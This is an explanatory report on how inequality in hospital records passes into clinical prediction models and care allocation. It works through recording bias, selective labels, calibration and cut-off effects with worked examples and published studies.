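# Inequality in Clinical Data and Inequality Added by Prediction Models

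## How a hospital database becomes a model that allocates care

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's medical record to estimate how likely an event is, such as death in hospital or an emergency transfer to intensive care. Hospitals can use these estimates to decide who gets scarce care. The model is built from the records of earlier patients, and some groups of those patients reached a doctor later than others or had fewer tests when equally ill. The model can carry these differences over to new patients, and it can also widen or narrow them. The final allocation alone rarely shows which happened, because a gap between groups can arise at several earlier points.

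*Does "AI" stand for augmenting inequality in the era of covid-19 healthcare?* (Leslie, Mazumder and colleagues, 2021) describes those points for the pandemic, from housing and working conditions through the medical record to the choices of the people who design and use a model. It argues from other people's findings and does not measure how much each point contributes. The points are easiest to see by following a single patient.

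### One patient, five steps

A hypothetical hospital has 200 patients and 60 monitored beds. Equipment at these beds continuously tracks heart rate, breathing and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading is abnormal. The hospital wants a model to help choose which patients get the monitored beds. One of the patients is a 58-year-old woman with pneumonia.

Her case begins with her illness, and illness affects some groups more than others. Leslie and colleagues point to overcrowded homes, jobs that people cannot stay away from and the effects of continual stress; people in more deprived areas died of covid-19 at more than twice the rate of people elsewhere. Her true need is whether, or how badly, she needs the monitored bed, and it depends largely on how ill she is. Often nobody observes true need directly, so doctors infer it, sometimes wrongly.

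A patient may go to the emergency department on the first day of fever or on the fifth, and staff then decide whether to admit her. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, examined 336,824 emergency visits by Black and White patients to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019. Staff admitted White patients after 51.0% of visits and Black patients after 36.0%. The hospital collects a few hours of data on patients it sends home and none on people who never come.

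Next, staff record what they see so they can treat her and bill for the treatment. Research is a secondary use of the record. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues explain in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (2023) that trained coders at the Boston hospital read the signed notes and then assign up to 39 billing diagnoses per stay. A test result exists only if somebody ordered the test. Chang and colleagues paired Black and White patients' visits that matched on age, sex, main complaint and triage rating (a score for urgency, typically from a nurse). Within those pairs, staff took blood cultures, which look for infection in the bloodstream, at 10.3% of White patients' visits and 9.5% of Black patients'. They tested for troponin, a marker of heart damage, at 17.2% of White patients' visits and 19.3% of Black patients'. These differences are small, but model builders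 often treat an untested patient as having had a normal result. If nobody cultures this woman's blood, an infection there may enter the data as no infection.

Even a measurement taken for every patient can be less accurate for some groups than for others. For example, skin tone affects readings from a pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin. Leslie and colleagues note that a model can hardly correct for this if nobody recorded skin colour.

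The fourth step is the score, which the model produces. The model cannot predict true need because the database doesn't record it, so its builders choose a recorded outcome, called the label, to stand in for need. For monitored beds, they might choose an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 48 hours. This choice is sensible but imperfect, because a transfer requires a nurse to notice that the patient is getting worse and a doctor to agree to move her. Other labels are much further from need. For example, the makers of a commercial tool used healthcare costs as a proxy for ill health.

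The builders also choose the features, which are the entries the model uses to make its estimate, such as age, temperature and oxygen level. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates fit the recorded outcomes of past patients as closely as possible. A model can fit those patients well but new ones badly, so the builders keep some patients' data out of training and check the model's estimates on this held-out data afterwards. The model gives each patient a score, usually an estimated probability of the recorded outcome.

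Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) followed these steps in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, using 376,211 emergency visits to the same Boston hospital. Their features were age, sex, time and manner of arrival, vital signs, the triage rating and the text of the main complaint. The recorded outcome was admission. They trained the model on 70% of the visits and held out 112,864, of which it classified 76.8% correctly. They then trained a second version with race among the features. Its overall accuracy was the same to three digits, but the average score rose by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and fell by 3.1 for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. Because the recorded outcome was a decision by staff, a high score in either version means that staff usually admitted similar patients, not necessarily that those patients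 needed admission.

A model's scores should also match how often the recorded outcome occurs. Among 100 patients who each have a score of 0.2, about 20 should go on to have it. This agreement is called calibration, and a model can be well calibrated overall but not for particular groups. In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) tested a widely used model that predicts death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. On held-out patients from Boston, it predicted an average risk of 10.4%, and 11.6% died. Its predictions were clearly too low for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65, and slightly too high for those on Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. On records from a different hospital system, the model underestimated risk by more, predicting 7.0% when 10.2% died.

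Calibration compares a model's scores with recorded outcomes, which may not reflect what care patients needed. An admission model could match the past admission rates of Black and White patients exactly and still repeat any mistakes staff made in deciding whom to admit.

The last step is allocation. The hospital sets a cut-off, the score at or above which a patient receives the resource. If the cut-off is 0.15 and the woman with pneumonia scores 0.12, she stays in an ordinary bed. Using the same cut-off for everyone can still treat groups differently, because fewer patients will reach it in a group whose risk the model underestimates. A cut-off can also miss most of the patients it is meant to identify. At the one Röösli and colleagues examined, the model flagged only about one in four of the Boston patients who later died. Staff may overrule a score, which can make the decision better or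 worse. Some clinicians will follow a faulty model too readily, and others will dismiss a sound one when it contradicts their preconceptions.

### Embedded and induced inequality

Suppose that before a hospital used a model, its doctors gave monitored beds to 30% of the patients in one group and 24% in another. This six-point difference is an embedded inequality because it is already in the records. The hospital then lets a model allocate the beds, and the shares become 30% and 20%. The inequality under the model is ten points. The induced inequality is the change from a stated baseline. With the doctors' past practice as the baseline, it is an increase of four points.

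Induced inequality depends on the baseline. If the hospital had previously used a paper checklist that produced a gap of twelve points, the same model with the same ten-point gap would have an induced inequality of minus two. A claim that the model made things worse must therefore state what the model is being compared with. The comparison must also cover the same patients, or very similar ones, because otherwise a change in who fell ill will look like an effect of the model.

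Usage in the literature varies. *Quantifying Health Inequalities Induced by Data and AI Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines the inequality "induced by a model" as the entire difference between groups when the model allocates care, including any difference that existed before the model. In the terms above, this is inequality under the model. A reader who takes it for the inequality the model added will blame the model for those earlier differences.

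None of these quantities establishes whether something is fair. In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Traag and Waltman (2022) reserve "bias" for an unjustified direct causal effect, such as an effect of a patient's race on a doctor's decision. A difference in outcomes may reflect such an effect or have another cause. They argue that even when the cause is clear, data cannot settle whether the effect is justified, because that is an ethical question.

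In the Boston data, the admission rate was 15.0 percentage points higher for White patients than for Black patients, but the White patients were older, with a median age of 55 against 46, and had more urgent triage ratings on average. Among matched visits, the gap was 2.7 points (37.7% and 35.0%), so most of the raw difference seems to be associated with age, sex, complaint and urgency. The remainder could come from unequal treatment or from aspects of illness that the matching missed. Only about half of Black patients' visits and a fifth of White patients' visits had matches, so the smaller gap describes a narrower set of people. The triage rating is itself a judgement that might differ by race, although White patients were still more likely to be admitted when Chang and colleagues left it out of the matching.

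A difference in how much care two groups receive can also be the right response to an earlier injustice. If bad housing makes one group sicker, that group should get more of the monitored beds, because an equal share would be too few for its needs.

### Allocation gap and severity gap

Researchers need more than one measure of inequality. The allocation gap is the difference between groups in the share of patients who receive the resource. The severity gap is the difference between groups in how ill patients are, either at the same score or among those who receive the resource. If recipients from one group are much sicker than recipients from another, patients in the first group may have had to be sicker to receive the resource.

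The two can disagree completely. For example, the 200 patients might fall into two groups of 100, A and B, with a reliable examination rating each patient's severity as 9 (grave), 6 (serious) or 3 (mild). Group A has 10 grave, 10 serious and 80 mild cases. Group B is sicker, with 20 grave, 20 serious and 60 mild. The hospital could give its 60 beds to the 30 sickest patients in each group or to everyone rated 6 or above.

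| Rule | Beds for A | Beds for B | Allocation gap | Average severity of recipients, A | Average severity of recipients, B | Severity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sickest in each group | 30 | 30 | 0 points | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Everyone rated 6 or above | 20 | 40 | 20 points | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

If each group gets an equal share of the beds, ten patients with mild cases in group A get beds while ten with serious cases in group B go without, even though the split looks fair when measured by the allocation gap. Using the same severity standard for both groups prevents this, but an auditor who counted only beds would object to that standard.

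The severity gap can also mislead, since it can appear even when both groups face the same standard. If group B had 30 grave and 10 serious cases under the single standard, its recipients would average 8.25 against 7.5 for group A, because group B would have more patients far above the threshold. Comparing patients at the same score largely avoids this problem.

Both measures can be zero even when the scores are badly wrong for one group. If, in the original groups, faulty records give very low scores to half of group B's grave cases and half of its serious cases, each group still receives 20 beds, and the recipients in each average 7.5. But 20 seriously or gravely ill patients in group B have no bed. The error shows only among the low scorers, where group B's patients are sicker than group A's, so a study that looks only at recipients cannot detect it.

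Measuring the severity gap also requires a better measure of illness than the score being examined. Wu and colleagues used blood tests such as creatinine, which reflects how well the kidneys work, and a count of chronic conditions. The blood tests are probably the safer measure, because the count of conditions rises with how often a patient is checked for them.

### The intensive care databases

Much of the evidence on these gaps comes from three databases that hospitals have opened to outside researchers. Two are versions of MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital whose admission figures appear above.

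MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports 53,423 intensive care stays by 38,597 adults. Their median age was 65.8 years, 55.9% were men, and 11.5% of hospital admissions ended in death. The database also includes 7,870 newborns. Röösli and colleagues drew a cohort of 18,094 patients from it, of whom 71.0% were White, 8.2% Black, 3.1% Hispanic and 2.4% Asian, so estimates for the smaller groups are imprecise.

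MIMIC-IV starts in 2008 and includes adults who came to the emergency department or were in intensive care. Many published studies use releases that stop in 2019; one of these has 50,920 intensive care patients with an average age of 64.7. The release that Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) describe in *MIMIC-IV* runs to 2022 and includes 364,627 people, of whom 65,366 had an intensive care stay and 141,175 visited only the emergency department. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap from 2008 to 2012, so finding the same result in both is weaker confirmation than finding it at two separate hospitals.

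*Potential source of bias in AI models*, a study of blood testing in patients with sepsis, says that patients or their relatives generally report the race recorded in MIMIC-IV, and that staff supply it when neither can. The racial mix changes between the emergency department and intensive care. Black patients accounted for 27.4% of the emergency department visits that Chang and colleagues analysed, but 11.9% of the intensive care cohort that Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025) assembled in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*. The drop does not prove unequal treatment, because the first figure counts visits while the second counts patients, and because the Black emergency patients were younger. But a model trained on intensive care records draws on a different population from the one seen in the emergency department.

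HiRID comes from the intensive care department of Bern University Hospital in Switzerland. *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset* (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) reports almost 34,000 adult admissions between January 2008 and June 2016, with most bedside readings taken every two minutes. Every admission gets a new patient number, so someone admitted three times appears as three people. According to *RMS*, a 2025 paper on a larger successor dataset, this first release left out patients who lacked the data for judging circulatory failure and patients on full mechanical circulatory support, so some of the sickest people in the unit are missing.

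HiRID and the intensive care records in MIMIC cover only patients admitted to intensive care, which seriously limits their use for studying who gets admitted. Measuring an allocation gap requires the number of patients in each group who could have had a bed, and HiRID lacks this information. MIMIC-IV comes closer because it includes people whom emergency staff sent home, but it excludes those who never reached the hospital. Researchers can still measure how ill the admitted patients were. If the women were sicker than the men, staff may have required women to be more ill before admitting them, or the women may have arrived later in their illness. Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Plečko and colleagues argue that poor access to primary care sends some minority patients to intensive care with preventable conditions, which raises their group's survival rate there.

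## Splitting an allocation gap into need, recording, estimation and cut-off

An allocation gap is the combined result of every step from the patients' illness to the hospital's decision. Two papers, one by economists and one by computer scientists, provide the arithmetic for separating the gap into its parts.

### From true need to score

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, treat the problem as bookkeeping. The outcome a model predicts is often not quite the outcome anybody cares about, so they write the recorded outcome as the outcome of interest plus a measurement error. In a hospital the outcome of interest is true need. The error is −1 for a patient who needs care but has no record of it, +1 for a patient whose record shows a need she doesn't have, and 0 for everyone else. The model then makes an error of its own, since its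 average score for a group may differ from the group's average recorded outcome. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives:

gap in scores = gap in true need + gap in recording error + gap in estimation error

Errors of the same size in both groups cancel out when the gap between the groups is calculated. The mortality model that Röösli and colleagues tested in Boston predicted too few deaths, with an estimation error of −1.2 points. If that error had been the same for every group, it would have added nothing to any gap between them.

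The gap in true need is not an error. If 30% of one group and 20% of another need a monitored bed, a model that is right on average about each group will give them average scores ten percentage points apart. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) likewise argues that group differences in data on earnings, arrests and test scores do not by themselves show that the data mismeasure anyone, although discrimination may well have caused the underlying differences.

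The split also helps identify who can reduce a gap. Rambachan and colleagues argue that people working on the algorithm can reduce only the recording and estimation terms, by finding a better proxy and better training data. A gap in need comes from social conditions, and closing it takes policy that addresses those conditions.

### From score to yes or no

Their formula ends at the score, but a hospital must then turn the score into a decision about whether a patient gets a bed. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) shows that this last step can turn a small gap into a large one. In its example, a company is replacing human hiring decisions with an automated system. In the previous round, people hired 49% of the women who applied and 51% of the men. The system's only information is each applicant's sex, so the best it can do is score every woman 0.49 and every man 0.51. The company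 then hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, which means all of the men and none of the women.

The gap was 2 points and is now 100. Two of those points were already in the records, and the cut-off produced the other 98. To measure this, Plecko and Bareinboim take each person's decision, coded as 1 or 0, and subtract the score. They call the result the margin complement. It is +0.49 for every man and −0.49 for every woman, a difference of 0.98. (They go on to divide it along causal pathways, a refinement that needs more machinery.)

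Their paper calls the earlier hiring decisions the "true outcome". In this report's terms, they are recorded outcomes, and the two inherited points could include discrimination by the people who did the hiring.

The example is extreme because everyone in a group has the same score, so the whole group falls on one side of the cut-off. The same mechanism can also hide a gap. If the earlier rates had been 20% and 45%, nobody would have reached the 0.5 cut-off, so the company would have hired no one and the 25-point gap would have shrunk to zero.

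This is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that the finished screening algorithm cannot add bias beyond what entered through the choice of outcome, inputs and training procedure. They are asking where discrimination can originate, while Plecko and Bareinboim are measuring the size of a gap. Somebody's choice of cut-off can widen a gap from 2 points to 100 without anybody intending it.

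### The combined identity

Neither paper gives a formula that runs all the way from need to allocation, but joining the two produces one. For each patient, let true need, the recorded outcome and allocation each be 1 or 0, and let the score be a probability. Then:

allocation = true need + (recorded outcome − true need) + (score − recorded outcome) + (allocation − score)

Everything on the right side of the equation cancels except allocation, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are. Averaging it within each group and subtracting one group's average from the other's splits the allocation gap into four terms, for need, recording, estimation and cut-off. The quantities in the equation must all be on the same scale. If a model predicts costs in dollars, its scores and labels must first be converted to a scale comparable with need.

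Suppose a hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients each. In group A, 200 patients need a monitored bed, and in group B, 300 do. Staff have recorded 200 patients in each group as needing one. The model's mean score is 0.20 in both groups. The hospital has 200 monitored beds and, using the model, gives 120 to group A and 80 to group B.

| Term | Group A | Group B | B minus A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
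| True need | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Recorded minus true | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Score minus recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allocation minus score | −8 | −12 | −4 |
| **Allocation** | **12%** | **8%** | **−4** |

Group B is sicker but gets fewer places. Under-recording cancels its ten extra points of need, the model's predictions match the records on average, and the cut-off puts it four points behind. Both groups have a negative entry in the cut-off row because the scores predict 400 cases and there are only 200 places. Only the four-point difference between −8 and −12 contributes to the gap.

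That difference may look odd, given that the two groups have the same mean score. It depends on how the scores are spread. These numbers would produce it:

| Score | Patients in A | Patients in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 110 |
| 0.10 | 840 | 810 |

With a cut-off of 0.60, only the patients in the top row get places. Scores might spread out like this if patients in group A had had more tests, which would let the model pick out their worst cases with more confidence. Suppose the hospital finds another 150 places and lowers the cut-off to 0.40. Group A gets 160 places and group B gets 190, so the cut-off term moves from −4 to +3, although the patients, model and scores have not changed. An auditor who calculates this term at only one cut-off may therefore learn little about the model beyond that cut-off.

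Hospitals often have to set the cut-off according to capacity. In an example that Plecko and Bareinboim built on MIMIC-IV, clinicians want to keep half of the patients in the most acute unit, choosing those most likely to die in hospital or stay in intensive care for more than ten days. The cut-off is then the median score, which changes with the mix of patients.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, provide some hospital evidence about this step. They tested 117 models that look for findings such as pneumonia in chest X-rays, each with one cut-off for all patients. Two of the hospitals, one in Boston and one at Stanford, had recorded race. Within each racial group, the researchers measured how reliably each model ranked X-rays with the finding above those without it. No model showed a statistically significant racial difference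 in ranking at either hospital. However, the false alarm rate, which is the share of X-rays without the finding that a model flagged anyway, differed significantly by race in 107 of the models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The median differences between the highest and lowest groups were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 such X-rays, respectively.

These results suggest that ranking patients about equally well in each group does little to prevent unequal decisions. They don't measure the cut-off term, because a model whose scores run too high for one group would produce the same pattern, and the identity counts that as estimation error. Lotfinia and colleagues also trained their models with extra weight on rarer outcomes, so the scores are not probabilities that can be subtracted from a decision. They warn that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equal performance. In Boston the median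 difference in ranking was 0.060, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it would have had to be about 0.08 to be detected.

Fixing one step changes the later ones, so in general a term does not equal the amount by which the gap would change if somebody fixed that step. Suppose staff found and recorded the 100 missing cases in group B, and the hospital retrained the model. If the 200 places then went to the groups in proportion to their recorded cases, group A would get 80 and group B 120. The allocation gap would go from −4 to +4. This is a change of eight points, although the recording term was ten, because the cut-off term would also have moved from −4 to −6.

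### What the records can show

A hospital can calculate the last two terms. For the estimation term, an analyst subtracts the share of recorded cases from the mean score in each group, preferably using patients whose data wasn't used to train the model. For the cut-off term, she subtracts the mean score from the share of patients who got a place. She doesn't need assumptions about who was really ill, but she does need a recorded outcome for every patient in the comparison, which she won't have if staff recorded outcomes only for the people they tested or admitted. She also needs many patients, because with 1,000 in each group and scores like those above, chance alone would typically move the estimation term by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction.

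The cut-off term is easy to compute for the model in use, because its scores and decisions are known. It is harder to compute for an ideal model that gives every patient the exact probability of the recorded outcome. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) points out that small errors in estimated probabilities can flip decisions near the cut-off, so the usual statistical guarantees need the extra assumption that few people are close to it. The hiring example violates that assumption about as badly as possible. If the company had records of only 100 past applicants of each sex, the men's hiring rate would fall below 50% by chance in nearly 40% of samples, and the company would then hire no men.

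Clinical records reveal only the sum of the need and recording terms. In the worked example, each group has 200 recorded cases, so the two terms add up to zero. Even if the records for group A are exactly right, group B's 200 recorded cases could arise in different ways. Group B might have 300 patients in need, of whom staff missed 100, which would make the terms +10 and −10. It might have 200 patients in need and no recording errors, which would make both terms 0. Or it might have 150 patients in need and 50 more whom staff recorded as cases although they didn't need the bed, which would make the terms −5 and +5.

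A bigger database doesn't help separate true need from how staff record it. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, show why by considering a planner who must choose people for a programme with limited room. Her data contain people's characteristics and their recorded outcomes, so any two theories of true need that predict the same records fit equally well. With enough data, her best course amounts to predicting the recorded outcome accurately and then correcting the prediction using her prior beliefs about how records relate to need. Those beliefs have to come from outside the database, such as from an examination that every patient receives or a study of how staff make their entries.

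Errors that matter to patients can also cancel out in an average. The recording term for group A is zero, but staff could have missed 50 patients who needed a bed and recorded 50 others as needing one when they didn't. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give an extreme case in which half of each group has the true characteristic, and a model classifies everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other incorrectly. Half of each group receives the favourable decision, so the allocation gap is zero.

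### Three baselines

We can judge the model in the worked example against three baselines: the recorded outcomes, the clinicians' previous allocation, and true need. Suppose that clinicians previously gave 130 of the 200 places to group A and 70 to group B. In the table, a negative number means that group B gets or has less than group A.

| Baseline | Gap in the baseline | Gap under the model | Change |
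|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Doctors' earlier allocation | −6 | −4 | +2 |
| True need | +10 | −4 | −14 |

So the same model took four points from group B, gave it two, or left it fourteen short.

Computer scientists often use recorded outcomes as the baseline. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, do this for software that marks school science tests. They take the gap between English learners and all other students in the share who get a high mark from the software, and subtract the gap in the marks that human raters gave. They call a positive result bias amplification. This difference equals the sum of the estimation and cut-off terms, so anyone with the records and the decisions can calculate it.

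Wang and colleagues also split the gap by type of mistake, which is useful in the hospital. If the scores above are well calibrated in both groups, 24 of group A's 120 places and 16 of group B's 80 go to patients with no recorded need. In group A, 104 patients with a recorded need get no place, compared with 136 in group B. Of group B's four-point shortfall, 0.8 points come from the extra places given to group A patients with no recorded need, and 3.2 from the additional group B patients with a recorded need whom the model does not select.

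The weakness of this baseline is that it starts from the records. A model that reproduced them perfectly would score zero, no matter how many of group B's cases staff had missed.

**The existing allocation.** A hospital deciding whether to switch on a model probably cares most about how it compares with existing practice, because the realistic alternative is to carry on as before. Existing practice is rarely neutral. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) found that Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent triage ratings than White patients across 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments. Yet doctors then evaluated them more intensively for the same main symptoms, which suggests that the ratings had been too low. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, a study of the triage scale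 that most American emergency departments were using, found that staff had misjudged urgency in almost a third of visits, and more often for Black and Hispanic patients. *Association of Sociodemographic Factors With Overtriage, Undertriage, and Value of Care* found that the seriously ill patients whom staff sent to general wards instead of intensive care after surgery were disproportionately female and Black.

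A model could improve on allocations like these and still be far from fair, or it could fail to change them. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when Allegheny County replaced a widely used questionnaire, which critics had called racially biased, with an algorithm for allocating housing. The new scores were distributed similarly across racial groups, and staff followed them more closely than they had followed the old ones. But the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities in who received housing services had narrowed. They attributed this partly to a substitute survey that staff used for people with poor data and partly to differences in eligibility, such as veteran status, neither of which would show up in a comparison of scores.

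The best way to establish this baseline is to run both systems at once. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared disparities in children's health with and without a decision-support algorithm. The estimates suggest that access to the tool reduced harm to Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children. In most cases the data also ruled out wider disparities by ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status, but that finding does not include race. The experiment measured harm to children, which is arguably closer to what matters than the share of families in each group who received a service.

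The first two baselines are the same when the recorded outcome is itself the earlier decision, as in the hiring example and in the hospital admissions model that Licoppe and colleagues trained.

**True need.** Most people who ask whether a model is unjust have in mind a comparison between the gap in allocation and the gap in true need, but usually nobody can make it. Yeom and Tschantz define "disparity amplification" as a gap in decisions that exceeds the gap in the characteristic that matters, and they accept that it is often impossible to test. Their measure ignores the direction of the gaps. Here the gap in allocation is 4 points and the gap in need is 10, so the model does not amplify disparity by their definition, even though the sicker group gets fewer places. They do say that the test can be evidence against a model but does not necessarily clear it. Keeping the plus and minus signs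 on the gaps avoids the problem.

The figure of −14 also somewhat overstates the model's effect. With 200 places for 500 patients in need, some will go without under any allocation. Sharing the places in proportion to need would give group A 80 and group B 120, a gap of +4. Group B is eight points short of that gap, and the other six points come from the shortage of places.

Since need cannot be observed directly, Yeom and Tschantz ask what an auditor would have to assume about it. She might assume that the groups have equal needs, that the records are accurate, or that some fraction of the recorded gap is real. If the recorded gap were ten points and she thought half of it reflected need, she would accept a gap of up to five points in the decisions. Assuming a fraction works when the records exaggerate a difference between groups, but it cannot account for group B's missed cases, because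 the recorded gap is zero and any fraction of zero is zero. An auditor who suspects that staff missed 100 of group B's cases has to add that number herself and support it with evidence from outside the database.

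## How unequal care distorts recorded outcomes, and how to detect it

A patient's illness becomes a recorded outcome only if she reaches a doctor, the doctor suspects the right condition and orders a test, the test detects it, and somebody enters the result correctly. If any of these steps fails more often for one group, that group will look healthier in the database than it is.

### How cases go missing

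Doctors sometimes examine a sick patient and misdiagnose them. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) note in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that women's heart attacks may present differently from men's. A doctor who expects the male pattern could mistake a woman's heart attack for indigestion and send her home. Her record would then show a consultation and a diagnosis of indigestion, but no heart attack and no sign of the error.

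In other cases nobody orders the test, and model builders often count the patient as healthy. They do this partly because expert review of every chart in a large database costs too much, and partly because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to anyone else. Common definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have this effect, because a patient without a blood culture cannot meet them. If the tests themselves are perfectly accurate, then for each patient:

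recorded outcome = true outcome × tested

Each quantity is 1 or 0. A sick patient whom nobody tests gets a 0, the same as a healthy one.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens use "disparate censorship" for any difference between groups in the share of patients tested, and "undertesting" for a difference in testing between patients at equal risk. Disparate censorship can be harmless, because a healthier group should have fewer tests. But a sicker group tested at the same rate as everyone else is probably undertested.

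In the Boston data (MIMIC-IV), the 2022 paper found that staff ordered several common tests less often for Black patients than for White patients, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. It covered 80,293 admissions of Black patients and 337,630 of White patients. These are raw rates, so they do not establish undertesting. A later matched comparison of emergency visits by Chang and colleagues comes closer to doing so. Matching cut the Boston gap in blood counts from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. The pattern was similar across 541,310 visits to a second hospital, in Michigan. After matching there, White patients had higher rates of blood counts (by 2.0 points), metabolic panels (1.9) and blood cultures (0.7), while Black patients had a higher rate of troponin tests (2.2).

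It is unclear how much gaps of this size matter. In the matched Boston visits, staff took blood cultures about 8% less often for Black patients. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as those taken, the records would understate infections among equally sick Black patients by about 8%. The real shortfall is probably smaller, because doctors presumably test the most likely cases first. For heart damage, the distortion would be in the opposite direction.

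Researchers can treat an untested patient's outcome as unknown instead of counting the patient as healthy. The data then have selective labels, because decisions about care determined which patients have a recorded outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes this problem in patients who have had a cardiac arrest. Doctors may withdraw life support from a patient who they think will not recover, and nobody then finds out whether she would have recovered with continued support. A model's accuracy among patients whose life support continued may be a poor guide to its accuracy for patients like her.

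Labels can also be wrong when patients were examined. For example, pulse oximeter readings depend on skin tone, and human annotators can make more errors for some groups than others. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) examined software that outlines structures in medical images and did worse on younger patients. The gap was 0.056 when measured against the ordinary labels and 0.040 against gold-standard labels, so the ordinary labels overstated a real gap by 40%. Errors can also add false cases instead of missing real ones. According to *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, the original diagnostic measures overdiagnosed children, while the new algorithm underdiagnosed children from marginalised groups.

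### Equal accuracy on unequal records

Distorted labels can also hide a gap completely. In the hospital from the worked example, 200 patients in group A and 300 in group B need a monitored bed, but staff have recorded 200 cases in each group. Suppose a new model flags 200 patients in each group, including 20 of the 100 patients in group B whose need nobody recorded.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
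| **Measured on the records** | | |
| Recorded cases flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Other patients flagged | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| **Measured on true need** | | |
| Patients in need flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Patients in need missed | 40 | 120 |

The model misses three times as many patients in need in group B as in the other group, and half of group B's apparent false alarms are patients who do need a bed. An analyst with only the records would instead conclude that the model is right about 92% of patients in both groups and makes the same kinds of mistakes in each. Checking the model on held-out patients would not reveal the problem, because their records have the same omissions.

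This makes label bias easy to overlook. The literature review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* coded 19% of instances of bias under labels and annotation, and 38% under unrepresentative data. Those shares are based on what researchers reported, so they don't measure how much bias each source contributes.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens studied when undertesting makes a model worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one group than in another. They showed that no gap appears, however unequal the testing, if the groups have the same mix of features and the same relation between features and illness, because the model cannot tell the groups apart. If one group has more high-risk patients, undertesting that group opens a gap, but undertesting the lower-risk group has little effect. In their simulations, the difference in within-group ranking accuracy stayed at 0.01 or less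 even when staff missed nearly all of the lower-risk group's cases. If illness presents differently in the two groups, a gap can open unless staff order tests based on the signs that indicate illness in each group.

The proofs rely on strong assumptions, including that the recorded features perfectly separate sick patients from healthy ones. As Lotfinia and colleagues' X-ray results suggested, ranking patients about equally well in each group does little to prevent unequal decisions when all groups share a single cut-off.

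### How selective labels can reverse a bias

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias instead of repeating it. Its main example is police searches, where bias leads to more searches of the disfavoured group and so more labels. The paper extends the result to decisions such as hiring, where bias produces fewer labels. Medical testing is like hiring in this respect.

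In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 patients, all with identical records. Doctors see how ill each patient looks, but nobody writes it down. In each group, 20 patients look very ill, 30 look somewhat ill and 50 look well, and their chances of having an infection are 60%, 20% and 4%, so each group has 20 infections. The doctors test everyone in group A who looks at all ill, but in group B they test only patients who look very ill.

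| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True infections | 20 | 20 |
| Patients tested | 50 | 20 |
| Infections found | 18 | 12 |
| Predicted risk, training on tested patients only | 36% | 60% |
| Predicted risk, counting untested patients as healthy | 18% | 12% |
| Predicted chance that doctors order a test | 50% | 20% |

The true risk is 20% in both groups. A model trained on tested patients alone overestimates it for everyone, but much more for group B, whose patients had to look sicker before doctors would test them. If the hospital prioritizes the highest scores, group B comes first. The model reproduces the doctors' bias, which is the familiar result, if untested patients are counted as healthy or if the model is trained to predict the doctors' decision.

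The general argument needs one definition. Call a patient's unrecorded risk the amount by which her risk, judged on everything the doctor knows, exceeds the average for patients with the same record. Then, for patients with a given record:

average outcome among tested patients = true average risk + average unrecorded risk of tested patients

A doctor with a stricter standard tests only patients whose unrecorded risk is high, which raises the last term. A stricter standard for a group therefore makes the model's scores for that group higher and less accurate. The reversal thus favours group B through a larger error.

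Rambachan and Roth illustrated this with records of more than 350,000 police searches in New York between 2008 and 2013. They deleted some searches to imitate different degrees of bias, retrained the models and found the pattern they had predicted for each choice of label. The simulation used the search rule from their theory, so it shows that the mechanism works on realistic data but not how common it is.

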